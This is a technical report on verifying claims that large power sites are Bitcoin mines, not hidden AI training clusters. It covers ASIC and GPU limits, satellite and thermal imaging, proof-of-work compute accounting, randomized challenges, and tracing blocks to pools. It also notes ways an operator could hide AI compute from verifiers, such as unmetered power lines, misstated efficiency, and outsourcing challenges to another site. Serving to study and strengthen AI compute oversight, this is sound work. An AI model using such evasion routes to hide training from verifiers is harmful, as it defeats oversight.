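The tenant may not be doing the computing either. CoreWeave, which supplied all of Core Scientific's AI hosting revenue in 2024 and 2025, rents its GPUs to other companies. A verifier investigating a training run in Denton might therefore have to question the landlord, then CoreWeave, and then CoreWeave's customer. Some chains of companies are longer. TheEnergyMag lists a $35 billion deal between the AI developer Anthropic and the cloud provider Lambda that also involves Nvidia and a Texas data centre belonging to Hut 8, which started in Bitcoin mining.

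A former miner that sells computing on its own GPUs knows more than a company that only leases out space. It knows how many chips each customer has rented, for how long, and usually how busy they are. A customer who rents thousands of linked GPUs for several months meets Baker and colleagues' threshold for a site worth checking. The provider still cannot be sure that the work is training rather than inference, and it may have no way to check if the customer has sole control of the software.

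Mining companies can also host machines for other miners, a business that brought Core Scientific 22% of its revenue in 2023. The hosting company can see whether the machines are ASICs, but its customers own them and receive the coins. To check a mining claim at such a site, a verifier may need records from the customers as well as from the operator who made the claim.

An AI lease is much easier to interpret. If the owner has leased 60 MW of a 100 MW site for AI servers and the tenant is using all 60 MW, a claim that the whole site is a mine is false, whatever the servers are computing.

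## Mining hardware, training hardware and the buildings they need

The simplest way to check a mining claim is to look at the machines, because their chips limit what they can do. Bitcoin ASICs cannot train a model, and GPUs cannot mine Bitcoin in useful quantities.

### Why an ASIC cannot train a model

To test a nonce, a miner applies the hash function SHA-256 to the block header, then applies it again to the result. SHA-256 splits data into 512-bit chunks and scrambles each one in 64 rounds of additions, bit shifts and logical operations on 32-bit numbers. Cryptographers call the scrambling of one chunk a compression.

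A mining chip has the SHA-256 hashing procedure fixed in its wiring. *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) uses a publicly documented mining chip, Goldstrike 1, as its baseline. The chip's hash engine consists of two SHA-256 blocks. The paper explains that designers can arrange the 64 rounds of SHA-256 as a pipeline, so that a new header can enter while earlier ones are still partway through. Each guess uses a different header but the same operations, and the engine has no program that an owner could replace.

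Manufacturers keep their newest designs secret, so outsiders cannot inspect every circuit. But miners choose machines largely for their efficiency, and a manufacturer that added circuits for general-purpose arithmetic would give up chip space that a competitor would use for hashing.

Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which SHA-256 circuits cannot do. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification sheet for its computing cluster, gives the H100 chip's peak speed as about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The chip also has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second from it. A hash engine holds only a header and some intermediate results, a few hundred bytes at most.

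Mining machines also lack fast connections to each other. Bitmain's *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual* (2025) describes a liquid-cooled version of the S23 with one network port, which carries at most 100 megabits a second. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending one copy through that port would take almost four and a half hours. NVIDIA lists 900 gigabytes a second of bandwidth between an H100 and neighbouring GPUs, enough to send the same copy in under half a second.

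Each mining machine contains one programmable part, a small processor that fetches headers and reports results. It is about as powerful as the processor in a cheap phone, which is too weak to make training a model at a mine practical.

The manual lists Bitcoin, Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin SV as the coins the S23 Hyd can mine. All three use the same hash function, so a hall full of working ASICs can be a genuine mine even if it never earns any bitcoin.

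### Why a GPU is hopeless at Bitcoin

A GPU can compute SHA-256 only by running a program, which takes several instructions for each round of the hash. The circuits that make the chip good at AI, such as its matrix multipliers and fast memory, contribute almost nothing.

Hashcat is a program that recovers passwords by hashing guesses, and its benchmark measures how fast a GPU computes the hashes. *Benchmark NVIDIA A800 80GB PCIe* (dosoos, 2025) reported 9,542 million SHA-256 hashes a second. The A800 is a version of the A100, the H100's predecessor, that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

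Those are single hashes of short inputs, which take one compression each. A Bitcoin guess takes three, two for the 80-byte header, which fills two chunks, and one for the second hash. The nonce is in the header's second chunk, so a miner can process the first chunk once and reuse the result for billions of guesses. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) describes further shortcuts that bring the average down to about 1.89 compressions. Halving the benchmark figure is therefore close enough, and gives about 4.8 billion Bitcoin guesses a second for the A800, or 0.0048 TH/s. One S21 mining machine makes as many guesses as 42,000 of these GPUs.

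Joules per terahash (J/TH) measures the energy a machine uses to compute a trillion hashes. It equals the machine's power in watts divided by its hashrate in terahashes per second. *GPU Benchmarking H100 A100*, a presentation by the HEPiX Benchmarking Working Group, which tests computers for particle physics, lists a power limit of 300 watts for the A100, the A800's equivalent. At that power, the A800 would use about 63,000 J/TH.

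The S21 uses 17.5 J/TH and the S23 Hyd uses 9.5. Bitdeer (2026), a rival manufacturer, announced a machine rated at 9.45 J/TH in April. If the GPU was running at its power limit, it needed about 3,600 times as much electricity per hash as an S21 and about 6,600 times as much as the newest machines. The benchmark did not record power, but even at half the limit the GPU would need more than 3,000 times as much as the newest machines.

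### A 100 MW hall filled with GPUs

Suppose an operator fills a 100 MW hall with H100s and uses them all to mine Bitcoin.

1. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the chip's own power at 700 watts, and its total at about 1.37 kilowatts once the rest of the server, the network and a share of the cooling are included. The hall can therefore run about 73,000 chips.
2. If an H100 does as much hashing per watt as the A800, each chip computes about 0.011 TH/s.
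3. Together, the 73,000 chips compute about 810 TH/s.

Four S21s would do the same work with 14 kilowatts.

The table compares the GPU hall with 100 MW mines of different ages. The efficiencies of the S9, S19 and S21 come from *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026). The mining figures leave out any cooling outside the machines, and including it would reduce them slightly.

| Machines in the hall | J/TH | Hashrate from 100 MW | Compared with the GPU hall |
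|---|---|---|---|
| S23 Hyd | 9.5 | 10.5 EH/s | 13,000 times |
| S21 | 17.5 | 5.7 EH/s | 7,000 times |
| S19 | 29.5 | 3.4 EH/s | 4,200 times |
| S9 | about 80 | 1.25 EH/s | 1,500 times |
| H100 GPUs | about 63,000 | 0.0008 EH/s | 1 |

The second step is the weakest, because the H100 is a newer chip and probably hashes more efficiently than the A800. Even if the H100 were ten times as efficient as the A800, the hall would produce only 0.14% of the hashrate of an S21 mine. A mine filled with S9s, which most miners retired years ago, would also produce far more than the hall.

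On a network of the size Blockstream estimates, the GPU hall would find a block about once in 24 years, while the S21 mine would find nearly 300 a year. A large GPU site therefore cannot use its own hashing to support a claim that it mines Bitcoin, however good its mining software is.

### How the buildings differ

The chips affect almost everything around them. The table describes a typical site of each kind, and there are exceptions to nearly every row.

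| | Bitcoin mine | AI training site |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | Often simple shelving | Server racks of 130 kW or more with current Nvidia systems |
| Cooling | Mostly fans and outside air, sometimes liquid | Liquid piped to the chips, with chillers or cooling towers outside |
| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries and generators, sometimes two grid connections |
| Internal network | Ordinary Ethernet | Very fast links within and between servers |
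| Floor loading | Light machines | Racks that can weigh more than a tonne |
| Staffing | Repairs can wait | Frequent repairs by trained technicians |

Most mines lack backup power, which Smolaks attributes to the economics of mining. An outage costs the miner some coins, but the hardware is cheap enough to treat as disposable, and electricity makes up nearly all of the operating cost. In a training run, an outage can destroy all the work done since the developer last saved the model.

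Power density distinguishes AI halls from old mines better than from new ones. An S23 Hyd miner is about the size of a large shoebox and draws 5.5 kilowatts, so twenty-four of them draw 132 kilowatts, as much as an AI rack. Based on the weight in Bitmain's manual, those twenty-four would weigh about 324 kilograms without pipes and water, whereas a current Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs weighs well over a tonne. A floor that can carry the miners may therefore need strengthening to carry the GPUs.

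**Liquid cooling** is no longer a sign of AI on its own, since Bitmain and Bitdeer both sell liquid-cooled miners. A need for chillers, which refrigerate the cooling water, is a better sign. Bitmain's S23 Hyd accepts water at 20 to 50°C, so in most climates a mine can cool the water with just fans and outside air. But some newer AI servers also tolerate warm water, so a site without chillers could still be an AI site.

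**Backup generators** are a stronger clue, because most mines have none. However, Epoch AI has found that backup capacity at AI data centres is sometimes much lower than the site's peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest ones.

The internal network is the hardest difference to explain away. A miner receives small pieces of work and sends back small results, so cheap cables are enough. Conventional training requires fast switches and thick bundles of cable between the racks. A hall of GPUs without this equipment could still do inference, because a single server can often run a trained model.

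Staffing depends on how often the machines break and how soon somebody must fix them. At Parshall's repair rate, a hall of 73,000 GPUs would need more than 12 repairs a day.

### What a conversion involves

A company that converts a mine keeps the land and the grid connection but often replaces most of the rest. Applied Digital built new halls in Ellendale, North Dakota. According to Smolaks, the company designed the first, a 100 MW building, for liquid cooling and racks of more than 300 kW. The design included two grid connections and at least two spare units for most types of cooling equipment, and it was meant to let staff service any part without shutting the building down.

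The building's design includes 1.36 million litres of chilled water to keep the chips cool if the power fails. If the water can warm by 10 degrees, it can absorb the heat of a 100 MW hall for about nine and a half minutes. A mine does not need such a tank because its operator can let the machines stop.

Epoch AI estimates that a new AI data centre costs about $30 billion per 1,000 MW of total power, with computing equipment making up around two-thirds of that. At this rate, a 100 MW site would cost about $3 billion. Converting a mine should cost somewhat less, but the owner still has to spend many months building or rebuilding the halls, with much of the work done outdoors.

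A small AI cluster inside a large mine needs much less construction. Koopmanschap and Barten note that equipment equivalent to 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with outdoor cooling units like those of an ordinary commercial building. A site with 1,000 H100s typically uses air-cooled chillers, the kind found on hospitals and hotels. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

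### What satellites can show

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public effort to find AI sites from above. In December 2026 its database listed 96 AI data centres, with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

The researchers first learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, then look for it in satellite images. They recognise a modern AI data centre by a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. Building permits and company documents often supply details that the images lack.

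They then estimate the site's power by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans:

computing power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the site's total power, the researchers multiply the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless they have better information.

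Researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit. Their model's estimates of computing power were between 77% and 118% of the reference values available for comparison. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because they had adjusted it using the same reference data. They expect 80% of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

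The method can give badly wrong estimates if the researchers misidentify the cooling equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. The model does not work for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may also miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

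For a mining claim, the more serious problem is estimating chips from power. When Epoch AI has no direct information about a site's hardware, it infers the likely chips from the owner and the opening date. That is reasonable for a known AI data centre, but at a mine the same calculation would produce an estimate of thousands of GPUs when the heat actually came from ASICs.

Epoch AI does not report testing its method on mines. It chose its three features to distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories, and its database includes only sites with specialised AI hardware. A mine has a substation and may have a lot of cooling equipment outside, so it could match two of the three features. Only the third feature, generators, would then count against the mining claim, and some AI sites have few generators.

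The four data centres that Joshua Clymer's classifier missed were also small, drawing 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten, who describe these results, warn that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis. They report how often the classifier recognised data centres but give no results for mines.

Without such a test, nobody can say how much a positive result should count against a mining claim. If the classifier flagged every large AI site but also 90% of large mines, a flag would be almost no evidence against the claim. If it still flagged every large AI site but only 5% of large mines, a flag would be 20 times as likely at an AI site as at a mine.

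A newer screening method uses public information about data centres instead of images. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a statistical model on sites with public evidence of AI use, then applied it to sites without such evidence. The paper treats the results as likely candidates, because a data centre may run AI work without publishing anything about it. Its definition of an AI-oriented site also includes mixed sites, so a verifier could not determine from a positive result how much of the power goes to AI.

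Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* agrees that optical images cannot show GPUs or other indoor hardware, but makes a good case for using them to follow construction. Images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres show most of the relevant equipment, though the small fans on air-cooled chillers are visible only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimetres. If new chillers and a row of generators appear beside a registered mine, a verifier has a reason to ask what the owner is building.

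Thermal images show which parts of a site are running. The British company SatVu (2025) released an image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, showing which cooling equipment and transformers were active and which were dormant. SatVu presented the image as near-real-time activity, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the satellite took it before its camera failed, and that SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it published the image. A verifier using such an image would need to know when it was taken.

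Heat does not show which chips a building contains, either. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays nearly constant all day, but that would also pick out cryptocurrency mines.

### What records and a walk-through can show

Purchase and customs records can identify hardware that satellite images cannot show. An invoice or import declaration may give the model, quantity and buyer, and an order for 10,000 GPUs is hard to confuse with an order for mining machines. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, which adapts anti-money-laundering methods, suggests combining trade records with building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. It offers these as examples and does not show that combining them would detect a hidden site.

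A purchase record shows that somebody bought the chips, but the chips may since have moved or changed owners. A lack of GPU purchases in a mining company's accounts is also weak evidence that its sites have no GPUs, because if the company rents out space, its tenants bring their own.

An inspector inside the building can tell ASICs from GPUs by their model numbers, and can open a few machines to check that the labels match the contents. The inspector can also see whether the machines are switched on, since ASICs that are off can't explain any of the site's electricity use. Multiplying the number of ASICs by their rated power gives the most they would normally draw, while a meter on their circuits measures their actual draw.

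A site visit has to include every room, because a visitor who saw only a few aisles could easily miss the GPUs. With four eight-GPU servers per rack, 1,000 H100s fill about 30 racks, and a 100 MW mine might have more than 28,000 mining machines around them.

Mining ASICs cannot train AI models, but finding them does not confirm that the whole site is a mine, because it may also contain hardware that can. A hall of GPUs disproves a claim that the hall mines Bitcoin, but not a claim that it mines another coin.

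### Testing a half-converted site

The 100 MW mine with five halls is a useful test case halfway through its conversion. Two halls mine Bitcoin with S21s, two hold H100s for AI, and one is empty. The site draws 80 MW, and its operator still claims that all of it goes to Bitcoin mining.

| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A visit to the two mining halls | About 11,400 ASICs, which cannot train a model | What the other halls contain |
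| A visit to all five halls | About 29,000 GPUs using half the site's power, so the claim is false | What the GPUs are computing |
| The operator's purchase records | Orders for mining machines | Any GPUs that belong to a tenant |
| Optical satellite images | Probably new cooling equipment and generators beside two halls | Which chips those halls contain |
| A thermal image | Four active halls and one cold one | Which of the active halls are mining |

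Only the visit to all five halls is enough on its own to refute the claim. The visit to the mining halls could even mislead the inspector, because everything the inspector saw would match the operator's claim.

Suppose the verifier cannot enter the site but has a reliable figure for its hashrate. The two mining halls produce about 2.3 EH/s, and the GPUs could add less hashrate than two S21s. If the operator had claimed that the whole site used S21s, the claim would fail, because 80 MW of S21s should produce about 4.6 EH/s.

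If the operator had not specified the machines, the same hashrate would be harder to interpret. A mine with mostly S19s and some S9s could average 35 J/TH, and would then need the full 80 MW to produce 2.3 EH/s. From outside, the half-converted site would look the same as a genuine mine with old, inefficient machines. The verifier would need to know which machines the site was using before the hashrate could confirm or refute the operator's claim.

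## Proof of work as evidence of electricity used

Unusually, a mine's output is also evidence of the work that produced it. In ten minutes, a 100 MW mine full of S21s computes about 3.4 billion trillion hashes. Its operator could send a verifier the best 800,000 results as a 64-megabyte file of block headers. An ordinary laptop could check every header in a few seconds, and the verifier could then estimate how many hashes the mine had computed to find them.

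### Why other computing is harder to check

Most computing leaves no evidence comparable to proof of work. To check a declared training run, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors repeat small parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors would need the developer's code, its training data and saved copies of the half-trained model, all of which a company or government may want to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart rate this method's feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years to develop. They rate using proof of work to check cryptocurrency mining as highly feasible in less than a year.

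Even a successful check of a training run can leave some computing unaccounted for. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they may perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in a run that needs only 10^25. An inspector who found this excess would have to decide whether it was innocent. Mining avoids this problem because every hash has the same small chance of success, whichever machine computes it.

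Baker and colleagues use the term analytic output verification for checks that examine a computation's output instead of repeating the computation. Cryptocurrency mining is their main example, and they consider such checks quick and nearly certain. They still class the method as supplementary, their label for any method that is too narrow to meet one of their verification goals or that a determined violator could evade. Authentic mining output is evidence that somebody mined, but a treaty inspector also needs to know that nobody used the remaining computing capacity for something forbidden.

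Scher and Thiergart attach a similar condition. They would use proof of work to confirm that computers declared to be mining really are mining, then count those computers' time towards a larger total. Under this method, called compute accounting, the operator must show that too little unverified time remains for a prohibited training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how an operator could use it to prove that a set of chips had no time for anything else, by showing that verified records of harmless work add up to the chips' full capacity.

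Both proposals are mainly about AI chips, whose capacity inspectors would measure in operations or hours. At a mine full of ASICs, the verifier can do the same accounting in megawatts by converting proofs to hashes and then hashes to electricity.

### From proofs to hashes

A Bitcoin hash is effectively a random whole number between 0 and 2^256 − 1, so the chance that it falls below the target, *t*, is *t* ÷ 2^256.

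Ozisik, Bissias and Levine (2017), in *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains*, define the difficulty *D* as 2^224 ÷ *t*. Substituting this into the probability gives

chance of success per hash = 1 ÷ (*D* × 2^32).

A proof at difficulty *D* therefore takes *D* × 2^32 hashes on average, where 2^32 is about 4.29 billion. Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, uses the same formula and notes that Bitcoin's exact definition differs slightly. The difference, about 0.0015%, is too small to matter here.

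If a site produces *N* proofs at difficulty *D* in *T* seconds, the estimate of its hashrate is

hashrate = *N* × *D* × 2^32 ÷ *T*.

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives the network's difficulty as 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026. At that difficulty, a block takes 6.23 × 10^23 hashes on average. Finding one every 600 seconds would take a hashrate of 1,038.6 EH/s.

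The formula assumes, as Rosenfeld does, that nobody has found a shortcut through the hash function.

### From hashes to megawatts

Multiplying the hashrate by the energy used per hash gives power:

power in watts = hashrate in TH/s × efficiency in J/TH.

A 100 MW mine full of S21s should therefore produce about 5.7 EH/s (100,000,000 W ÷ 17.5 J/TH) if the miners use all the power. If cooling and other equipment used 5 MW, the hashrate would be about 5.4 EH/s.

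At the current difficulty, the site should find 0.79 blocks a day, or about 24 in a 30-day month. Each block takes roughly 3,030 megawatt-hours of electricity to find on average, a little more than the site uses in a day.

Calculating a mine's expected blocks from difficulty is safer than calculating them from its share of the network's hashrate, because a site's chance of success per hash does not depend on how much anyone else is mining. People often multiply that share by 144, the number of ten-minute intervals in a day, which gives 0.82 blocks a day with a network of 1,000 EH/s. But the network rarely finds exactly 144 blocks a day. BTC Mining Markets counted an average of 154.9 a day between 14 and 27 November, and 130.8 a day in the period before.

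Difficulty can change a lot within a year. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that it fell from a record 155.97 trillion in October 2025 to 124.93 trillion in June 2026. At the same hashrate, the 100 MW site would have mined an average of 22 blocks a month at the peak and nearly 28 at the low. A verifier comparing different months should therefore add up the difficulties of the blocks instead of counting them.

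### How luck affects the estimate

A single proof is poor evidence of how much work a miner did to find it. About one block in ten takes less than a tenth of the average work, and a few take several times the average. Trying for longer also doesn't bring a miner closer to success. Rosenfeld points out that someone who has mined for three months without finding a block has the same expected wait as on the first day.

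The estimate improves as the number of proofs grows. When a site's hashrate and the difficulty are constant, the number of blocks it finds follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events that happen at a constant average rate. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the error due to chance, is

relative standard error = 1 ÷ √(expected number of proofs).

With 24 expected blocks, the standard error is about 20%. A genuine 100 MW mine would find between 15 and 33 blocks in about 95% of months. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) studies a related problem, how many miners together control more than half the network's hashing. It recommends giving a range when the observed blocks are consistent with more than one answer. A verifier should likewise give a range when estimating a mine's power use in megawatts.

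Suppose the 100 MW site mines with only 68 MW and uses the other 32 MW for Parshall's two-year training run. It should find about 16 blocks a month. But a site mining with all 100 MW would find 16 or fewer in about 6% of months, so one such month would be weak evidence against the mining claim.

Counting blocks is a much better way to expose a site that does no mining at all. A genuine 100 MW mine has less than a 5% chance of going four days without a block, and almost no chance of going a month without one. The verifier has to know which blocks came from the site, which is a separate problem when the site mines through a pool.

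Shares remove most of the uncertainty due to luck. At a share difficulty of one million, an S21 finds a share about every 21 seconds and uses about 21 watt-hours of electricity per share. The whole site produces about 1,330 shares a second.

| Evidence from the 100 MW site | Expected number | Standard error | Equivalent in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in a month | 24 | 20% | 21 MW |
| Blocks in a year | 289 | 6% | 6 MW |
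| Shares in one minute | 80,000 | 0.35% | 0.35 MW |
| Shares in ten minutes | 800,000 | 0.11% | 0.11 MW |

Shares give a precise estimate of the site's hashrate because so many machines submit them. A single S21 would submit only about 28 shares in ten minutes, so a hashrate estimate based on them would be nearly as uncertain as one for the whole site based on a month's block count.

Instead of sending every share, the operator can publish regular status reports, as Ozisik and colleagues suggest. Each report contains only the header with the lowest hash found since the last report. The more hashes a miner computes, the lower its lowest hash is likely to be. If *V* is the average of these lowest hashes over many reports, the miner computes an average of about 2^256 ÷ *V* hashes per reporting interval. Anyone can check the reports by hashing the headers.

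An estimate from *n* status reports has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √*n*. A mine that sent one 80-byte header a minute would supply 1,440 reports a day, totaling about 115 kilobytes. That would be enough to reduce the error to 2.6%.

Ozisik and colleagues compared this method with block counting on a simulated network of ten miners. Over 5,000 seconds, or about eight blocks, estimates from blocks alone had an error of 35%. The error fell rapidly as more of the miners sent a report every 15 seconds. They designed the method to help merchants judge the risk of fraudulent payments, but a verifier could use it to check a mining claim. Unlike block counting, it requires the miner's cooperation.

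### Unexplained power and the efficiency of the machines

Once the verifier knows the site's hashrate, the remaining power is a subtraction:

unexplained power = measured power − (hashrate × J/TH) − verified cooling and other ordinary uses.

The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. Suppose a site draws 100 MW and shares show that it computes 3.33 EH/s. The table leaves out cooling.

| Average efficiency of the machines | Power needed for 3.33 EH/s | Unexplained power |
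|---|---|---|
| 30 J/TH | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| 17.5 J/TH (S21) | 58 MW | 42 MW |
| 15 J/TH | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| 9.5 J/TH (S23 Hyd) | 32 MW | 68 MW |

Counting more shares would not show which row is right, because shares from old and new machines look the same.

The verifier can still work out how inefficient the machines would have to be for the claim to be true. Dividing 100 MW by 3.33 EH/s gives 30 J/TH. Mining can account for all the site's power if the site has S19s, but not if the operator's records show that it has only S21s.

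Scher and Thiergart discuss power accounting, which compares a data centre's measured power with the amount its known chips should use. They warn that this is difficult when a site has both older and newer chips, or both AI and non-AI chips. Mines often contain several generations of machines, and a partly converted mine could also have both AI and non-AI chips.

For example, a genuine mine might use 50 MW for S19s and 50 MW for S21s. Together they would produce about 4.6 EH/s. A verifier who assumed all the machines were S21s would calculate that they needed only 80 MW and wrongly report the other 20 MW as unexplained.

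Baker and colleagues face a similar problem when estimating how much computing an AI data centre has done. They suggest that the verifier assume the operator uses its chips very efficiently, so that the operator cannot hide capacity by using them more efficiently than expected. But honest operators with less efficient systems may then be unable to account for all their capacity. For a mining site, the verifier would assume the most efficient machines on sale. If the verifier assumed 9.5 J/TH, a genuine S21 mine drawing 100 MW would appear to have 46 MW of unexplained power.

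To reduce such false alarms, Baker and colleagues propose using the best efficiency that operators can achieve in practice and helping operators reach it. For a mine, measuring the machines' actual efficiency makes more sense, because the owner is unlikely to replace 28,000 working machines to satisfy an inspector.

The verifier can do this by choosing a random sample of machines, metering their electricity and counting their shares. In a day, a hundred S21s would submit about 400,000 shares of difficulty one million, so luck would add an error of about 0.16%. The verifier would need to sample each model separately and know how many of each were running. The machines should keep their normal settings during the test, because adjusting their speed or voltage changes the energy used per hash.

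An error in the machines' assumed efficiency matters far more than the randomness of the shares. At 5.7 EH/s, an error of 1 J/TH changes the power estimate by 5.7 MW, which is about fifty times the standard error from ten minutes of shares and enough to run about 3,600 H100s on Parshall's figures. A verifier who wants to rule out a small AI cluster should therefore put more effort into measuring the machines' efficiency than into collecting more shares.

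### Showing that the work is recent

Before matching shares to a meter reading, the verifier needs to know that the machines did the work during the period the reading covers. Bitcoin headers help establish this because each contains the hash of the previous block, which nobody could have known before a miner found that block. The machines must therefore have computed the share afterwards.

The time the verifier receives the share is the latest the work could have been done. A share that arrives five minutes after the previous block must be less than five minutes old. A share handed over a month later is much weaker evidence of when the work took place, since a machine could have computed it at any time in that month. The header also contains a timestamp, but the miner chooses it.

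A verifier can get stronger evidence by supplying a random number, called a challenge, for the miner to include in its work. A test might go as follows:

1. The verifier generates the number, sends it to the operator and records the time.
2. The operator's software places the number in the transaction that pays the miner. This changes every header the machines hash.
3. The machines search for shares at a difficulty the verifier has chosen.
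4. The operator returns the successful headers, along with the data linking each one to the number.
5. The verifier checks the headers, rejects any duplicates or late arrivals, and calculates the hashrate.

Nobody could have prepared these shares before the test, because nobody knew the number yet. The operator also cannot substitute shares that other miners produced for their own purposes, because those shares would not contain the number.

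A site that mines through a pool would need the pool's help to include the number, or would have to connect its machines to the verifier's server for the test. Even if the machines earned nothing for ten minutes, a 5.7 EH/s site would lose only about 0.017 bitcoin, or $1,000, at the payment rate and bitcoin price that BTC Mining Markets reported in late November.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues used similar challenges to investigate whether GPUs were busy with other work. The challenges included a random value and a trusted timestamp. They measured how long an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre GPU, took to find each answer. Over 1,000 solutions, the times followed the exponential pattern expected of a random search.

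When the GPU ran a language model while solving the puzzles, its answers slowed moderately with a small model that used about 2 gigabytes of memory, and more with a larger one that used about 9 gigabytes. The challenger could therefore detect from the response times that the GPU was also running another program, but this took many samples because individual times varied so much.

A ten-minute test at a mine covers only those ten minutes. To check a month's electricity use, the verifier could collect shares or status reports throughout the month and compare them with meter readings for the same hours. The verifier could instead issue challenges at random times, as Monfared and colleagues do in one of their other tests. Random challenges require less data, but the verifier can only estimate what the site was doing between challenges.

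### Where the work was done and what else was running

A Bitcoin header does not record where it was hashed. A company with mines in Texas and Norway could answer a challenge from either site with equally valid shares. The response time would not reveal which site answered, because sending a header across the world takes a fraction of a second, while finding a share takes a random and usually much longer time.

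Monfared and colleagues treat this as outsourcing, in which another computer solves a puzzle meant for a particular GPU. To make it harder, they design puzzles that need a GPU's large, fast memory, so that an ASIC or an ordinary processor would be at a disadvantage. This does not work for Bitcoin, whose hash function needs very little memory. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence to link the hashing to a site, which could come from access to the machines or their network connections.

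Even if the verifier knows that the shares came from the site, the shares do not show what the rest of the site was doing. Monfared and colleagues could detect a language model because it competed with the puzzle for the same chip. A Bitcoin ASIC and a GPU in the next hall have only the site's electricity supply in common. If that supply is large enough for both, the ASICs produce shares at the same rate whether or not the GPUs are running.

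The verifier can detect the GPUs' electricity use only if the meters measure it. Baker and colleagues recommend checking AI data centres for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling and electrical equipment. The same checks would be useful at a mine. If a second power line supplied an AI hall, the mine's shares could account for every megawatt on the main meter and the verifier would still miss the hall.

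## Attributing blocks and hashrate to a particular site

Proof of work shows that somebody computed a certain number of hashes, but not where. To use public mining data to check a claim about one site, a verifier has to trace blocks to a pool, then to a customer's account at the pool, then to the company behind the account, and finally to a building.

| Link | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
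| Block to pool | Text and payment address in the block | One pool may be passing on another pool's work |
| Pool to account | The pool's login and share records | The pool keeps them private |
| Account to company | Contracts and customer records | The account holder may not own the machines |
| Company to building | Hashrate and power readings for each site | One account can cover several sites |

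Only the first link is normally open to the public.

### From a block to a pool

Every Bitcoin block begins with a coinbase transaction, which pays the new coins and fees to whoever produced the block. Pools usually add a short text to it called a coinbase tag, such as F2Pool's "/F2Pool/". The transaction also contains a reward address, the Bitcoin address that receives the money, and many pools use the same one for months.

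In *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools*, Romiti, Judmayer and colleagues (2019) attributed the blocks of Bitcoin's first ten years by reward address, and used the tag only when they did not recognise the address. Any miner can write another pool's name in the tag, but one who used another pool's reward address would give that pool the reward.

The study's method identified the producer of about 96% of the blocks from the last 13 months of the study. Its sources disagreed about only 684 of the 556,400 blocks examined. Attribution to a named pool is therefore fairly reliable, as long as the name on the block belongs to the pool that did the work.

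### Pools that share templates or custody

A pool chooses which waiting transactions to put in its next block. This produces a block template, which the pool turns into jobs for its customers' machines. Two pools that choose independently will usually produce slightly different templates, so identical templates suggest that one pool is copying or forwarding the other's work.

In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher 0xB10C compared 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations over about three and a half months. Each job summarises its transactions in a dozen or so hashes, the first covering one transaction, the second two, the third four, and so on. 0xB10C's similarity score gives the last hash half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on back to the first. If two pools' jobs have ten hashes each and only the first seven match,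 the score is about 12.5%, because the three that differ cover most of the transactions.

Two pools that probably worked independently scored 1%. AntPool, which belongs to the mining-machine manufacturer Bitmain, scored 99% with Poolin and 98% with BTC.com. The high scores suggest that the smaller pools are proxy pools, which pass a larger pool's jobs on to their own customers.

A proxy pool may replace the larger pool's tag and address with its own. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* points out that the relationship then cannot be detected from the blocks alone. Other proxies leave the tag unchanged. From July 2024 the pool Braiins sometimes forwarded jobs from Foundry, the largest pool, so a mine with an account at Braiins could have found a block labelled as Foundry's.

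Some pools also share a custodian. According to the Bitcoin publication TFTC, the developer Mononaut found that one custodian controlled the reward addresses of at least nine pools with 47% of the network's hashrate. No BS Bitcoin's *AntPool & Bitmain Acting as 'a Pool of Pools'* reports speculation that this is because Bitmain insures smaller pools against bad luck and collects their rewards in return.

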